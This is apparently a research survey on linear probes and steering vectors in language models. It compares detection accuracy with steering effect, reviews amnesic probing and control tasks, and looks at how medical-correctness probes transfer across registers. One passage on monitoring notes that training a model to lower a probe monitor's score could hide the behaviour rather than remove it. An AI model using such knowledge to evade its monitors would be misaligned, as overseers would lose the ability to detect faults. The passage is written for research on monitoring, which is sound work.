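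In the main experiment, detection was best near c = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. It fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was best much closer to the mean difference:

| Concept | Model | Best c for detection | Best c for steering | Steering at c = τ, relative to the mean difference | The same, with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | τ–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
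| Truthfulness | Qwen | τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The ranges contain the values of c that scored within one standard error of the best one. The last column comes from a control experiment in which the detection and steering texts had the same format. In the main experiment, the sentiment probe read up to 120 words of a review but steered from a short prompt with a different ending.

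This control matters most for sentiment, where an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference in the main experiment. With matched texts, that advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. But in all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was still closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was.

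The mean difference does not always steer better than a probe. For truthfulness in Gemma, removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19, so the direction at c = τ steered better. In the main experiment, the best sentiment probes steered about as well as the mean difference.

Sadeghi and Becker explain most of the pattern with a simple approximation. Suppose the concept responds only to the part of the push that points along the mean difference. Then the steering effect of a direction, relative to that of the mean difference, is

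(strength allowed by the budget / strength allowed for the mean difference) × cosine similarity with the mean difference.

Near the detection end, directions have a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, while the budget allows a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as the mean difference's. A direction with a cosine of 0.3 and a push 1.4 times as strong should therefore have 42% of the mean difference's effect. Across the directions in each family, this prediction correlated with the measured effect at 0.91 or higher. The prediction was too low for Gemma and for the best sentiment directions in Llama and Qwen, so something besides the component along the mean difference must contribute to the effect in those cases.

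The approximation also suggests why AxBench's probe steers so badly. The probe gains accuracy by using dimensions that cancel noise, such as the formality dimension in the earlier two-dimensional example. Those dimensions help detect financial risk, but steering along them changes the text's formality or has no effect. Unlike the mean differences in this study, AxBench's mean difference detects concepts as well as its probe does. AxBench has only 144 training texts per concept, which may be too few for the covariance correction to improve accuracy. The probe could then lose steering ability without becoming more accurate.

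### How far does the separation extend?

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment at ten depths in each of the three models, using a coarser family of six directions. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the range of directions that steered best was closer to the mean difference. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where steering along the mean difference pushed the model slightly towards false answers.

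The 60 combinations are far from independent tests, because they involve two concepts and three models, and nearby layers of a model hold similar activations. The rule also allowed the ranges for detection and steering to overlap, as long as the steering range extended further towards the mean difference. In 55 of the 59 cases, the ranges didn't overlap, which is stronger evidence.

The best steering direction also stayed at 3τ or beyond in every combination when the researchers varied the allowed side effect from a quarter of the chosen level to four times that level. The result also held in the four cases where they could test steering by rotating activations towards a direction instead of adding the direction to them. In the other two cases, rotation never produced a large enough side effect.

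The study's most important limit for comparing training objectives is that it computes all these directions from a formula. A trained logistic probe can find a different direction, since with few examples and a weak penalty it approaches the maximum-margin direction. The study also includes no direction trained through the model, so we can't tell from it how ReFT-r1 would rank or whether it would still beat the mean difference at the same level of side effects.

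Matching the directions' side effects on neutral sentences doesn't ensure that they match on the task, where the same push may be more disruptive. A change in the log-probability of an answer also needn't change which answer the model gives. AxBench, by contrast, judges full responses under strong pushes, but doesn't equalise side effects. Both kinds of test favour the mean difference over probe-like directions, which makes it less likely that either result is an artefact of its measure.

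The difference between detecting and steering is less clear for a third concept, "unknown". Sadeghi and Becker fitted directions for it using trivia questions that a model either could or couldn't answer correctly in six attempts. On questions that the model had answered wrongly and was uncertain about, steering along the mean difference increased the share of "I don't know" responses by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Steering along the direction chosen for detection increased it by 32, 28 and 18 points. The detection direction therefore steered about as well as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma, but less well in Llama.

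### Detection survives errors in the direction better

Detection and steering directions also differ in how well they transfer to another model. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between their models' activations, using neutral text with no concept labels. A steering direction is a shift in activations, so they transferred it with the map from the first model to the second. A probe scores activations, so to use it in the second model they mapped that model's activations back into the first model's space, which is equivalent to applying the transpose of the reverse map to the probe's weight vector w.

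For truthfulness and sentiment, the transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the second model's own probe. The transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, which was less than the probes kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. These percentages measure different things, and AUROC has a ceiling that hides losses. On a scale without that ceiling, the probes kept 65% to 79% of their separation between classes, and they still kept more than the mean differences did in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, so some of the loss may come from the maps rather than from differences between the models.

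AxBench shows a similar pattern for ReFT-r1, whose directions lost more steering than detection performance when mapped between models. Directions mapped from the 9B model to the 2B model at layer 20 had an AUROC of 0.954 and a steering score of 0.444, compared with 0.965 and 0.509 for directions trained in the 2B model. Mapping from the 2B model to the 9B model raised AUROC slightly, from 0.966 to 0.974, but lowered the steering score from 0.630 to 0.541.

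They also trained a model to produce a ReFT-r1 direction from only a concept's description. For concepts absent from its training data, AUROC at layer 20 was 0.945 in the 2B model and 0.965 in the 9B model, close to that of ordinary ReFT-r1. Steering scores were 18% and 26% lower than those of ordinary ReFT-r1, respectively. Apparently, a small error in the direction can leave the ranking of texts almost unchanged but still make steering noticeably worse.

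### Three factors behind a steering effect

The cosine with the mean difference describes a direction without saying what later layers do with it. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, look at that later computation. They choose a set of tokens that express the concept and ask how fast their total probability changes as the push grows. For a small push along v, the rate is a product of three numbers:

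capacity × responsiveness × alignment.

Let z be the change in each candidate token's score from a push of size 1 along v, and let r be 1 for each concept token and 0 for every other token. Capacity is the standard deviation of z, responsiveness is the standard deviation of r, and alignment is the correlation between z and r. All three weight each token by its current probability.

In the earlier three-token example, the model gave "loan" a probability of 0.1, "river" 0.1 and "the" 0.8. A push along the first coordinate raises the score of "loan" by 1, lowers that of "river" by 1 and leaves "the" unchanged. If "loan" is the only concept token, capacity is √0.2 ≈ 0.45, responsiveness is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, and alignment is about 0.75. The product of the three is 0.1, so a push of 0.1 raises the probability of "loan" by about 0.01. A push along the second coordinate changes no scores, so its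 capacity is zero, however well that coordinate detects financial text.

Responsiveness depends only on P, the total probability of the concept tokens, and not on the direction. It equals √(P(1 − P)), which is only 0.03 when P is 0.001, so even an ideal direction has little effect in sentences where the concept would be out of place. Shafran and Geva found that when pushes left the text fairly fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%.

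Sadeghi and Becker's trivia experiment fits this account. The push towards "unknown" produced many more "I don't know" responses to uncertain errors, but increased them by only 5, 4 and 2 percentage points for errors the model kept repeating. Even a random direction with the same side effect moved the uncertain answers by 7, 9 and 1 points.

Across 50 concepts in four models, Shafran and Geva found that low capacity reduced the steering effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Poor alignment could reverse the effect, so that the same direction promoted its concept in one sentence and suppressed it in another. Capacity was also concentrated in a median of 23 to 47 effective dimensions, depending on the model, or roughly 1% of the total. These dimensions changed with the context.

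Mean differences had 26.4% more capacity than linear probes, which agrees quite well with the study that held the side effect fixed. For small pushes, the KL divergence is proportional to the square of the product of strength and capacity. So if a push along probe-like directions can be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong at the same KL divergence, the mean difference must have about 30% to 50% more capacity. The two studies measure capacity over different tokens and texts, so closer agreement would be a coincidence.

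Higher capacity alone doesn't make a direction better for steering, because it increases the effect on the concept and the side effects by the same factor. If we hold the side effects fixed, we can push a direction with twice the capacity only half as far. The quality of steering then depends on alignment, which is how much of the change in the output goes towards the concept.

One weakness of this approach is that Shafran and Geva count a token as expressing the concept if it occurs in the positive texts but never in the neutral ones. This works for place names, but it would miss the financial risk in a description of depositors queuing outside a bank if every word in the description also occurs in the neutral texts. The measured effects may therefore represent lexical concepts better than semantic ones.

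### Probes confined to directions that matter

Shafran and Geva use these findings to train a causal probe, which still learns to classify labelled examples but has its direction confined to a subspace with high capacity. Median steering performance was 17% to 118% higher than with ordinary linear probes, depending on the model, while concept detection was only about 3% lower.

The two-dimensional example shows why there is a trade-off. If later layers ignore the formality coordinate, a causal probe can't use it, so its direction is (1, 0) instead of the Fisher direction (1, −0.8). With both directions scaled to length 1, the effect on the output rises by 28%, but AUROC drops from 0.88 to 0.76 because the probe can no longer cancel the noise from formality. The actual loss in detection was much smaller, probably because a space with thousands of dimensions has others that help cancel noise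 and that later layers also use.

In that example, pushing harder along the original direction could improve steering just as much, because the ignored coordinate does nothing. Working within the subspace is therefore useful only if it has some other benefit. It might avoid disturbing the model, since a large push along the ignored dimensions could still have an effect. Training within the subspace can also find a better-aligned direction than removing the ignored dimensions from the old one.

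The improvement also starts from a low base. AxBench's linear probe had a steering score of 0.098, and raising that by 118% would give 0.21, a little below the mean difference's score and less than half of ReFT-r1's. This comparison is rough because the tests differ, but it suggests that a classification loss with a constraint from the model can achieve part of the steering improvement that training through the model provides, with slightly lower accuracy.

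### Concepts with many values

So far, each concept has been either present or absent. Appapogu and colleagues test concepts with many values, such as animals, countries and days of the week. A good representation of "animals" should make the model write only about animals, and about many different animals rather than always dogs. Their benchmark, MAxBench, compares ten methods on six concepts in four models.

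In this comparison, ReFT-r1 and one version of the mean difference each use a single direction. The method called "Probe" trains a classifier to tell the members of a concept apart, for example cats from horses, and extracts several directions from the classifier's weights. It then adds an offset b, the average activation on examples of the concept. A second version of the mean difference also combines several directions with this offset. Such a combination is called an affine subspace.

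Affine subspaces steered more reliably than single directions and covered more members of each concept, though no method consistently did better than prompting. Most of the subspaces' advantage came from the offset, not the choice of directions, so a gap between ReFT-r1 and "Probe" in this benchmark is not evidence that classification trains better steering directions than next-token loss.

The offset probably works well because it contains the mean difference. To steer, Appapogu and colleagues choose a random point s in the representation and replace the activation h with

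(1 − α)h + αs.

If s is the offset b, this adds α(b − h) to the activation. On neutral text, h averages μ₀, and b is the average activation μ₁ on examples of the concept. The average change is then α(μ₁ − μ₀), which is steering along the mean difference. The directions taken from the classifier only add variation around that change, which may help the model mention different animals.

A single direction has no offset, and the sampling rule puts it at a further disadvantage. The random point is s = zw, where z is drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, so as described, half of the samples push the activation opposite to the learned direction. The formula also shrinks the original activation to 1 − α times its size without moving it towards typical activations for the concept. ReFT-r1 was trained to add a positive multiple of its direction to an otherwise unchanged activation, so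 this is a poor test of it.

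## What does high detection accuracy fail to show about a feature?

A high AUROC shows that a detector for financial risk ranks texts well when they resemble those in the test set. It does not show that the model represents financial risk, that the model uses this representation when it generates text, that the detector's direction is the model's feature for financial risk, or that the detector will work on text from other sources. People often infer these claims from a high AUROC, but any of them can be false even when the AUROC is 0.95.

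### Does the model represent the concept?

A probe can score well because the model has organised its activations by the concept, or because the probe has learned the task from simpler information, such as the word's identity. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to tell these apart. Its probes predict one of 45 part-of-speech tags from a word's activation in ELMo, an early language model with recurrent layers.

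For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed. "Bank" might always count as an adverb, for example, whatever the sentence. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with such labels, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, the results were:

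| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the large neural network can memorise arbitrary tags almost as well as it learns real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the network to 10 hidden units barely reduced that accuracy and made arbitrary tags much harder to memorise.

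Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe did slightly worse on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, and barely better than on an untrained network (96.3%). On the random tags, it scored 75.7% with the untrained network, 71.2% with the first layer and 65.2% with the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on what the model learned from context.

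Researchers still use the method. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns random tags to words in the same way. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to AUROC. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when researchers patch it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

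### Capacity is not the only problem

Control tasks rest on the assumption that accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan questioned this in *Probing via Prompting*. Their prompt-based method had learned less on its own than ordinary probes in other tests, yet it scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags. By that measure, it would be the least selective method they tried. They concluded that pretrained activations can contain information that helps with a control task. Hewitt and Liang's results support this, since the same linear probe scored from 65% to 76% on random tags depending on which activations were used.

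For a lexical concept such as "mentions of the word 'bank'", the label depends only on the word, as it does in a control task. A token-level detector for this concept could therefore have a selectivity near zero even though the model clearly represents the word.

High selectivity doesn't rule out a confound either. On AxBench, a detector that recognised only which model wrote a text would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity would be high. Barez and colleagues therefore put it too strongly when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

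Shuffling the labels completely has the same weakness. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto used this check on probes that separate correct from incorrect medical answers. Mean AUROC fell to 0.488 with shuffled labels, which they take as confirmation that the probe detects correctness. But AUROC would also fall to about chance if the probe relied on some other clue that correlates with the real labels, such as the way exam writers phrase wrong answers. The check mostly guards against mistakes in the experiment, such as test examples leaking into training.

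Pimentel and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) summarises. Processing a text can't add information about it, so a model's activations never contain more information about financial risk than the text itself does. The claim that a model represents a concept is therefore interesting only if it means that the model makes the concept easy to extract. A linear probe is a reasonable test of that, but only when compared with what is easy to extract from the text directly. On AxBench, word counts alone reached an AUROC of 0.914, so much of what the probes extract was already easy to extract from the text.

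### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Even if the model represents a concept, later layers may ignore it. Elazar and colleagues tested this by removing the information and checking whether the model's predictions changed. They call the method amnesic probing. It starts by training a linear classifier for a property, such as part of speech. If the classifier uses a single direction w of length 1, the next step replaces every activation h with

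h − (h · w) w,

which sets its score along w to zero. A new classifier then looks for the property in what remains, and the process repeats until no linear classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. The rest of the model then runs on the altered activations.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words. Because any change to the activations might make the predictions worse, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. With nothing removed, BERT predicted the word in the text about 94% of the time.

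| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction after random removal | Word prediction after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
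| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

A probe can tell where phrases start with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing this information from the model's activations made its word predictions very slightly more accurate. Coarse part-of-speech information was only a little easier to detect, but removing it lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, far more than removing random directions did.

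Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is not correlated with importance to the model. The table shows that a property's probe accuracy doesn't always match its importance, but it can't establish that the two are uncorrelated in general. With only six properties, the measured correlation of 0.085 is also compatible with a strong correlation in either direction.

### Problems with removing information

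Removal can make a property look more important than it is. The 738 directions for grammatical relations are nearly all of BERT's 768 dimensions, so removing them left the model little other information to use. In a second experiment, where BERT predicted hidden words, removing these directions and removing random ones both reduced accuracy to 4.67%, so the drop is no evidence about grammatical relations.

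The procedure also removes whatever is correlated with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained the final prediction step. Accuracy recovered for most properties but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so the removal had destroyed other information too. They caution against interpreting the results causally, because the classifiers can pick up any feature correlated with the label.

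Removing a property can also make it look unimportant when it isn't. The finding about phrase boundaries comes from tests in which BERT could see the words and mostly had to copy them. When the words were hidden, removing information about phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. The drops are small but consistent with the model using this information. Removal had a larger effect in the middle layers than in most others, so the model may have finished using the information before the last layer.

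When a procedure removes only what a linear classifier can read about a property, later layers can sometimes rebuild the property from what remains. Elazar and colleagues used such a procedure to remove coarse part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers. With the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

The training objective affects how much removing a probe's direction impairs detection. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the Fisher direction, (1, −0.8), was the best detector. Removing it leaves the direction (0.8, 1), along which a probe still has an AUROC of 0.63. Removing the mean difference, (1, 0), leaves only the second coordinate, where AUROC is 0.5.

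Whenever two classes have the same average activation, no linear probe can achieve a lower cross-entropy on those examples than a constant guess, because logistic regression's loss is convex and its gradient at w = 0 is zero. A property with 41 classes has at most 40 independent differences between class averages, so removing 40 directions would be enough to make the averages equal. Elazar and colleagues removed 738 because they found the directions with maximum-margin classifiers, one round after another. The best direction for detecting a property can therefore be a poor one to remove when testing whether the model uses that property.

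### Replacing a concept instead of removing it

A drop in accuracy after removal shows damage, but not what kind. It is stronger evidence of use if an intervention produces a specific change that the researcher predicted. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, test colours in models that read both images and text. With unit directions v_red and v_blue, they change each activation to

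h − (h · v_red) v_red + (h · v_red) v_blue,

which moves the activation's "red" score over to "blue". This made a Qwen model describe a red rose as blue while its text stayed fluent.

Directions based on average activations were consistently better at this than probe directions, which matches the steering results for the mean difference. For colours, however, the averages came from images with a single shape, while the probes were trained on scenes with several objects, so the simpler images could explain part of the advantage. A successful replacement also shows only that the model can respond to the direction, not that it normally relies on it.

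Two models can also behave differently when a concept is about equally easy to detect in both. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) trained probes for whether a response is appropriate, meaning that it either complies with a harmless request or refuses a toxic one. The best accuracy was about 90% in Llama-2-chat and 85% in Mistral-instruct, a gap that could easily be chance with 128 test examples. But Mistral complied with 89% of the test prompts and Llama with only 48%.

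Mistral may still use the concept for something other than refusing, but the probe's accuracy didn't predict how often the model refused. Steering along these directions also didn't make responses more appropriate. The directions seemed to mix appropriateness with compliance in general.

### Is this direction the feature?

Even if the model represents a concept and uses it, high detection accuracy doesn't show that the detector's direction is the one the model uses. For example, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the AUROCs of AxBench's native, mapped and generated ReFT-r1 directions differ by at most 0.009, but the steering score is 0.630 for the native direction, 0.541 for the mapped one and 0.466 for the generated one.

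The mapped direction has a slightly higher AUROC than the native one but steers less well, so choosing by AUROC would select the worse direction for steering. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 in both models on the same list of up to 16,000 concepts, then fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from one model's directions to the other's. Fitting the map over thousands of concepts may average out some of the noise in individual directions, which could explain the mapped direction's higher AUROC.

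The two-dimensional example shows that two directions can detect a concept equally well but steer differently. The mean difference, (1, 0), has an AUROC of 0.76. The direction (1, −1.6) has the same gap between the class averages and the same variance within each class, because 1 − 2 × 1.6 × 0.8 + 1.6² = 1. Its AUROC is therefore also 0.76, although the two directions are 58° apart. If later layers respond only to the first coordinate, a push of length 1 along (1, −1.6) has 53% of the effect of an equally long push along (1, 0). With thousands of dimensions, a detection test can't distinguish between the huge number of directions that share any given AUROC below the maximum.

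The generated directions may also capture a broader concept than the one described. Given the Chinese title of the *Tao Te Ching*, the model trained to generate directions produced one that favoured words such as "ethical", "moral" and "ethics" most. A direction for ethics would probably rank texts about the *Tao Te Ching* above most other texts, but steering along it would produce writing about ethics rather than the book. If most of the negatives in a test are unrelated texts, a direction for ethics and a direction for the book would both score well.

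A feature may not correspond to a single direction. Elazar and colleagues needed 18 rounds of removing directions before a linear classifier could no longer detect the start of a phrase. The first successful probe had therefore found only one of many usable directions, so its accuracy didn't show that the model used that one.

### What SAE latents add

Sparse autoencoders allow a similar test without training a new direction. On AxBench, choosing each concept's latent by its AUROC on the training texts, instead of by its description, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve the steering score, which went from 0.165 to 0.157.

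Chance can't explain the better detection, because the selected latents also separate the test texts. With 72 positives and 72 negatives, the best of 16,000 unrelated latents would reach an AUROC of roughly 0.69 on the training texts by luck, but only about 0.5 on new ones.

The selected latents were not better for steering than the original ones. In head-to-head comparisons on each concept, they won 48.8% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Some of them may respond to a genre or to GPT-4o-mini's style instead of the concept. Counting how often the same latent was chosen for unrelated concepts would help show this and would need no new training.

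Arad and colleagues (2025) distinguished input features from output features. An input feature responds to a recognisable pattern in the text the model reads, and an output feature has a recognisable effect on the text it writes. A latent for "bank" might be active on every mention of a bank but hardly make the word more likely. Another might make banking words more likely and be active mostly just before they appear. The first latent would have a higher AUROC on finished texts, although the second would be better for steering. The same distinction applies to trained directions. A classification objective trains a direction to act as an input feature, the supervised steering vector is trained to act as an output feature, and ReFT-r1 trains one direction to act as both.

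### Will the detector work on other text?

The medical study gives the most direct evidence because it changes one thing at a time. Mishra and colleagues took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of American medical licensing exam questions, and paired each with its correct answer and a wrong one. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial registers, then trained probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100 in all four registers. They also trained logistic probes on some medical specialties and tested them on others, and tried the textbook probe on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions.

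| Model | AUROC on textbook wording, logistic | Change with register, logistic | Change with register, mean difference | Change with specialty, logistic | Change on MedMCQA, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.733 | −0.064 | −0.045 | −0.053 | −0.22 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.768 | −0.085 | −0.079 | −0.010 | −0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.795 | −0.126 | −0.073 | −0.016 | −0.23 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.802 | −0.104 | −0.101 | −0.045 | −0.20 |

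Changing the specialty made little difference, while changing the register lowered AUROC by about 0.1. Changing the exam lowered it most, to between 0.52 and 0.60. On a third set of exam questions, MMLU-medical, the average drop was 0.12, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the new source.

The mean difference lost less performance than logistic regression when the register changed in all four models, though two of the gaps are tiny. Its advantage was clearest on clinical notes, the hardest register, where its AUROC was 0.07 higher on average. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the L2 penalty makes the logistic probe depend too much on textbook wording. But a stronger penalty moves logistic regression closer to the mean difference, so it seems more likely that the penalty was too weak.

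The two-dimensional example suggests why. The Fisher direction has an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.76 for the mean difference, because it uses the correlation between the coordinates to cancel noise. If that correlation disappears in clinical notes, the correction adds noise instead, and the Fisher direction's AUROC falls to 0.71. If the correlation reverses, it falls to 0.66. The mean difference stays at 0.76 in both cases because it doesn't use the correlation.

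Mishra and colleagues also investigated the large drop on MedMCQA. Rewriting 100 of its questions in MedQA's format left AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.559 compared with 0.561, and the drop was larger than the effects of register and specialty combined. By elimination, they suspect the cause is how exam writers construct the wrong answers. This is plausible, but harder questions would also lower AUROC, because a probe can't detect the correct answer in a model's activations if the model doesn't know it. Training a new probe on MedMCQA and comparing it with the transferred one on the same questions would help to show whether the transferred direction no longer fits or the model lacks the knowledge.

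The textbook probe's results on text written by people varied by model. On 84 questions that members of the public had posted online, its AUROC was 0.695 in Qwen and 0.680 in Llama, but only 0.606 and 0.542 in the two Gemma models. Training on all four registers instead of one recovered an average of 0.061 on the non-textbook registers, so more varied training text solves part of the problem.

A probe that still ranks examples well in a new register may need a different threshold to classify them. For one model, the best threshold varied from 0.04 to 1.00 between registers. The probabilities were also badly calibrated, with an average gap of 0.34 between the probe's confidence and its accuracy. Rescaling the scores using a small set of labelled examples reduced the gap to 0.135, which is still large.

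### When a reliable correlate is enough

High detection accuracy can still make a probe useful for monitoring. If a score reliably goes with wrong medical answers, it helps someone decide which answers to check, even if the model never uses the probe's direction and many other directions would also work. By this argument, a monitor only has to work on the text it will actually see, and questions about representation and use matter to people who want to explain the model.

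Mishra and colleagues consider linear probes viable for monitoring within one dataset but not as a safety check that transfers between datasets, and they say that an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80 is not good enough to protect patients. If the scores for correct and wrong answers are Gaussian with equal spread, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.80 that flags 5% of correct answers catches about 32% of wrong ones. At an AUROC of 0.60, it catches about 10%.

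A monitor also has to outperform simpler alternatives. The medical probes ranked answers better than two measures of the model's uncertainty, by 6 to 11 AUROC points over one and 13 to 31 over the other. But in the two larger models, asking the model whether the answer was correct and using the probability of "Yes" worked about as well as the probe.

The monitoring argument is weak because it assumes the monitor will be reliable. A correlate that the model doesn't use can disappear when the text changes, as the correlation in the two-dimensional example did. Training the model to lower the monitor's score could also remove the correlate and leave the behaviour. Evidence that the model uses the direction would make both failures less likely, so it has some value even for someone who only wants a monitor. But the monitor would still need to be tested on the new text, and one that repeatedly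 passes such tests is useful even without an explanation.

### The further test that each inference needs

AxBench tests how well directions detect a concept and the effect of adding them, but not the effect of removing them. Its data would make removal easy to test. For each concept, a researcher could remove the direction from the activations while the model processes held-out text about the concept, and measure how much the next-token loss rises. Comparing the results for the probe, mean-difference, ReFT-r1 and random directions would show whether any of them carries information the model needs to predict that text.

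| Inference from a high AUROC | Further test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the concept | Train the same kind of detector on meaningless labels that allow the same shortcuts, and compare the real detector with word counts and an untrained model | The controls do almost as well |
| The model uses the concept | Remove the concept from ordinary text about it, or replace it with another, at several layers | Predictions change no more than with random directions |
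| This direction is the feature | Compare its effects with those of other directions that have the same AUROC | Other directions have equal or stronger effects on the concept for the same side effects |
| The detector will work on other text | Apply it, with its threshold unchanged, to new sources and authors, and train a second detector there for comparison | The second detector does much better |
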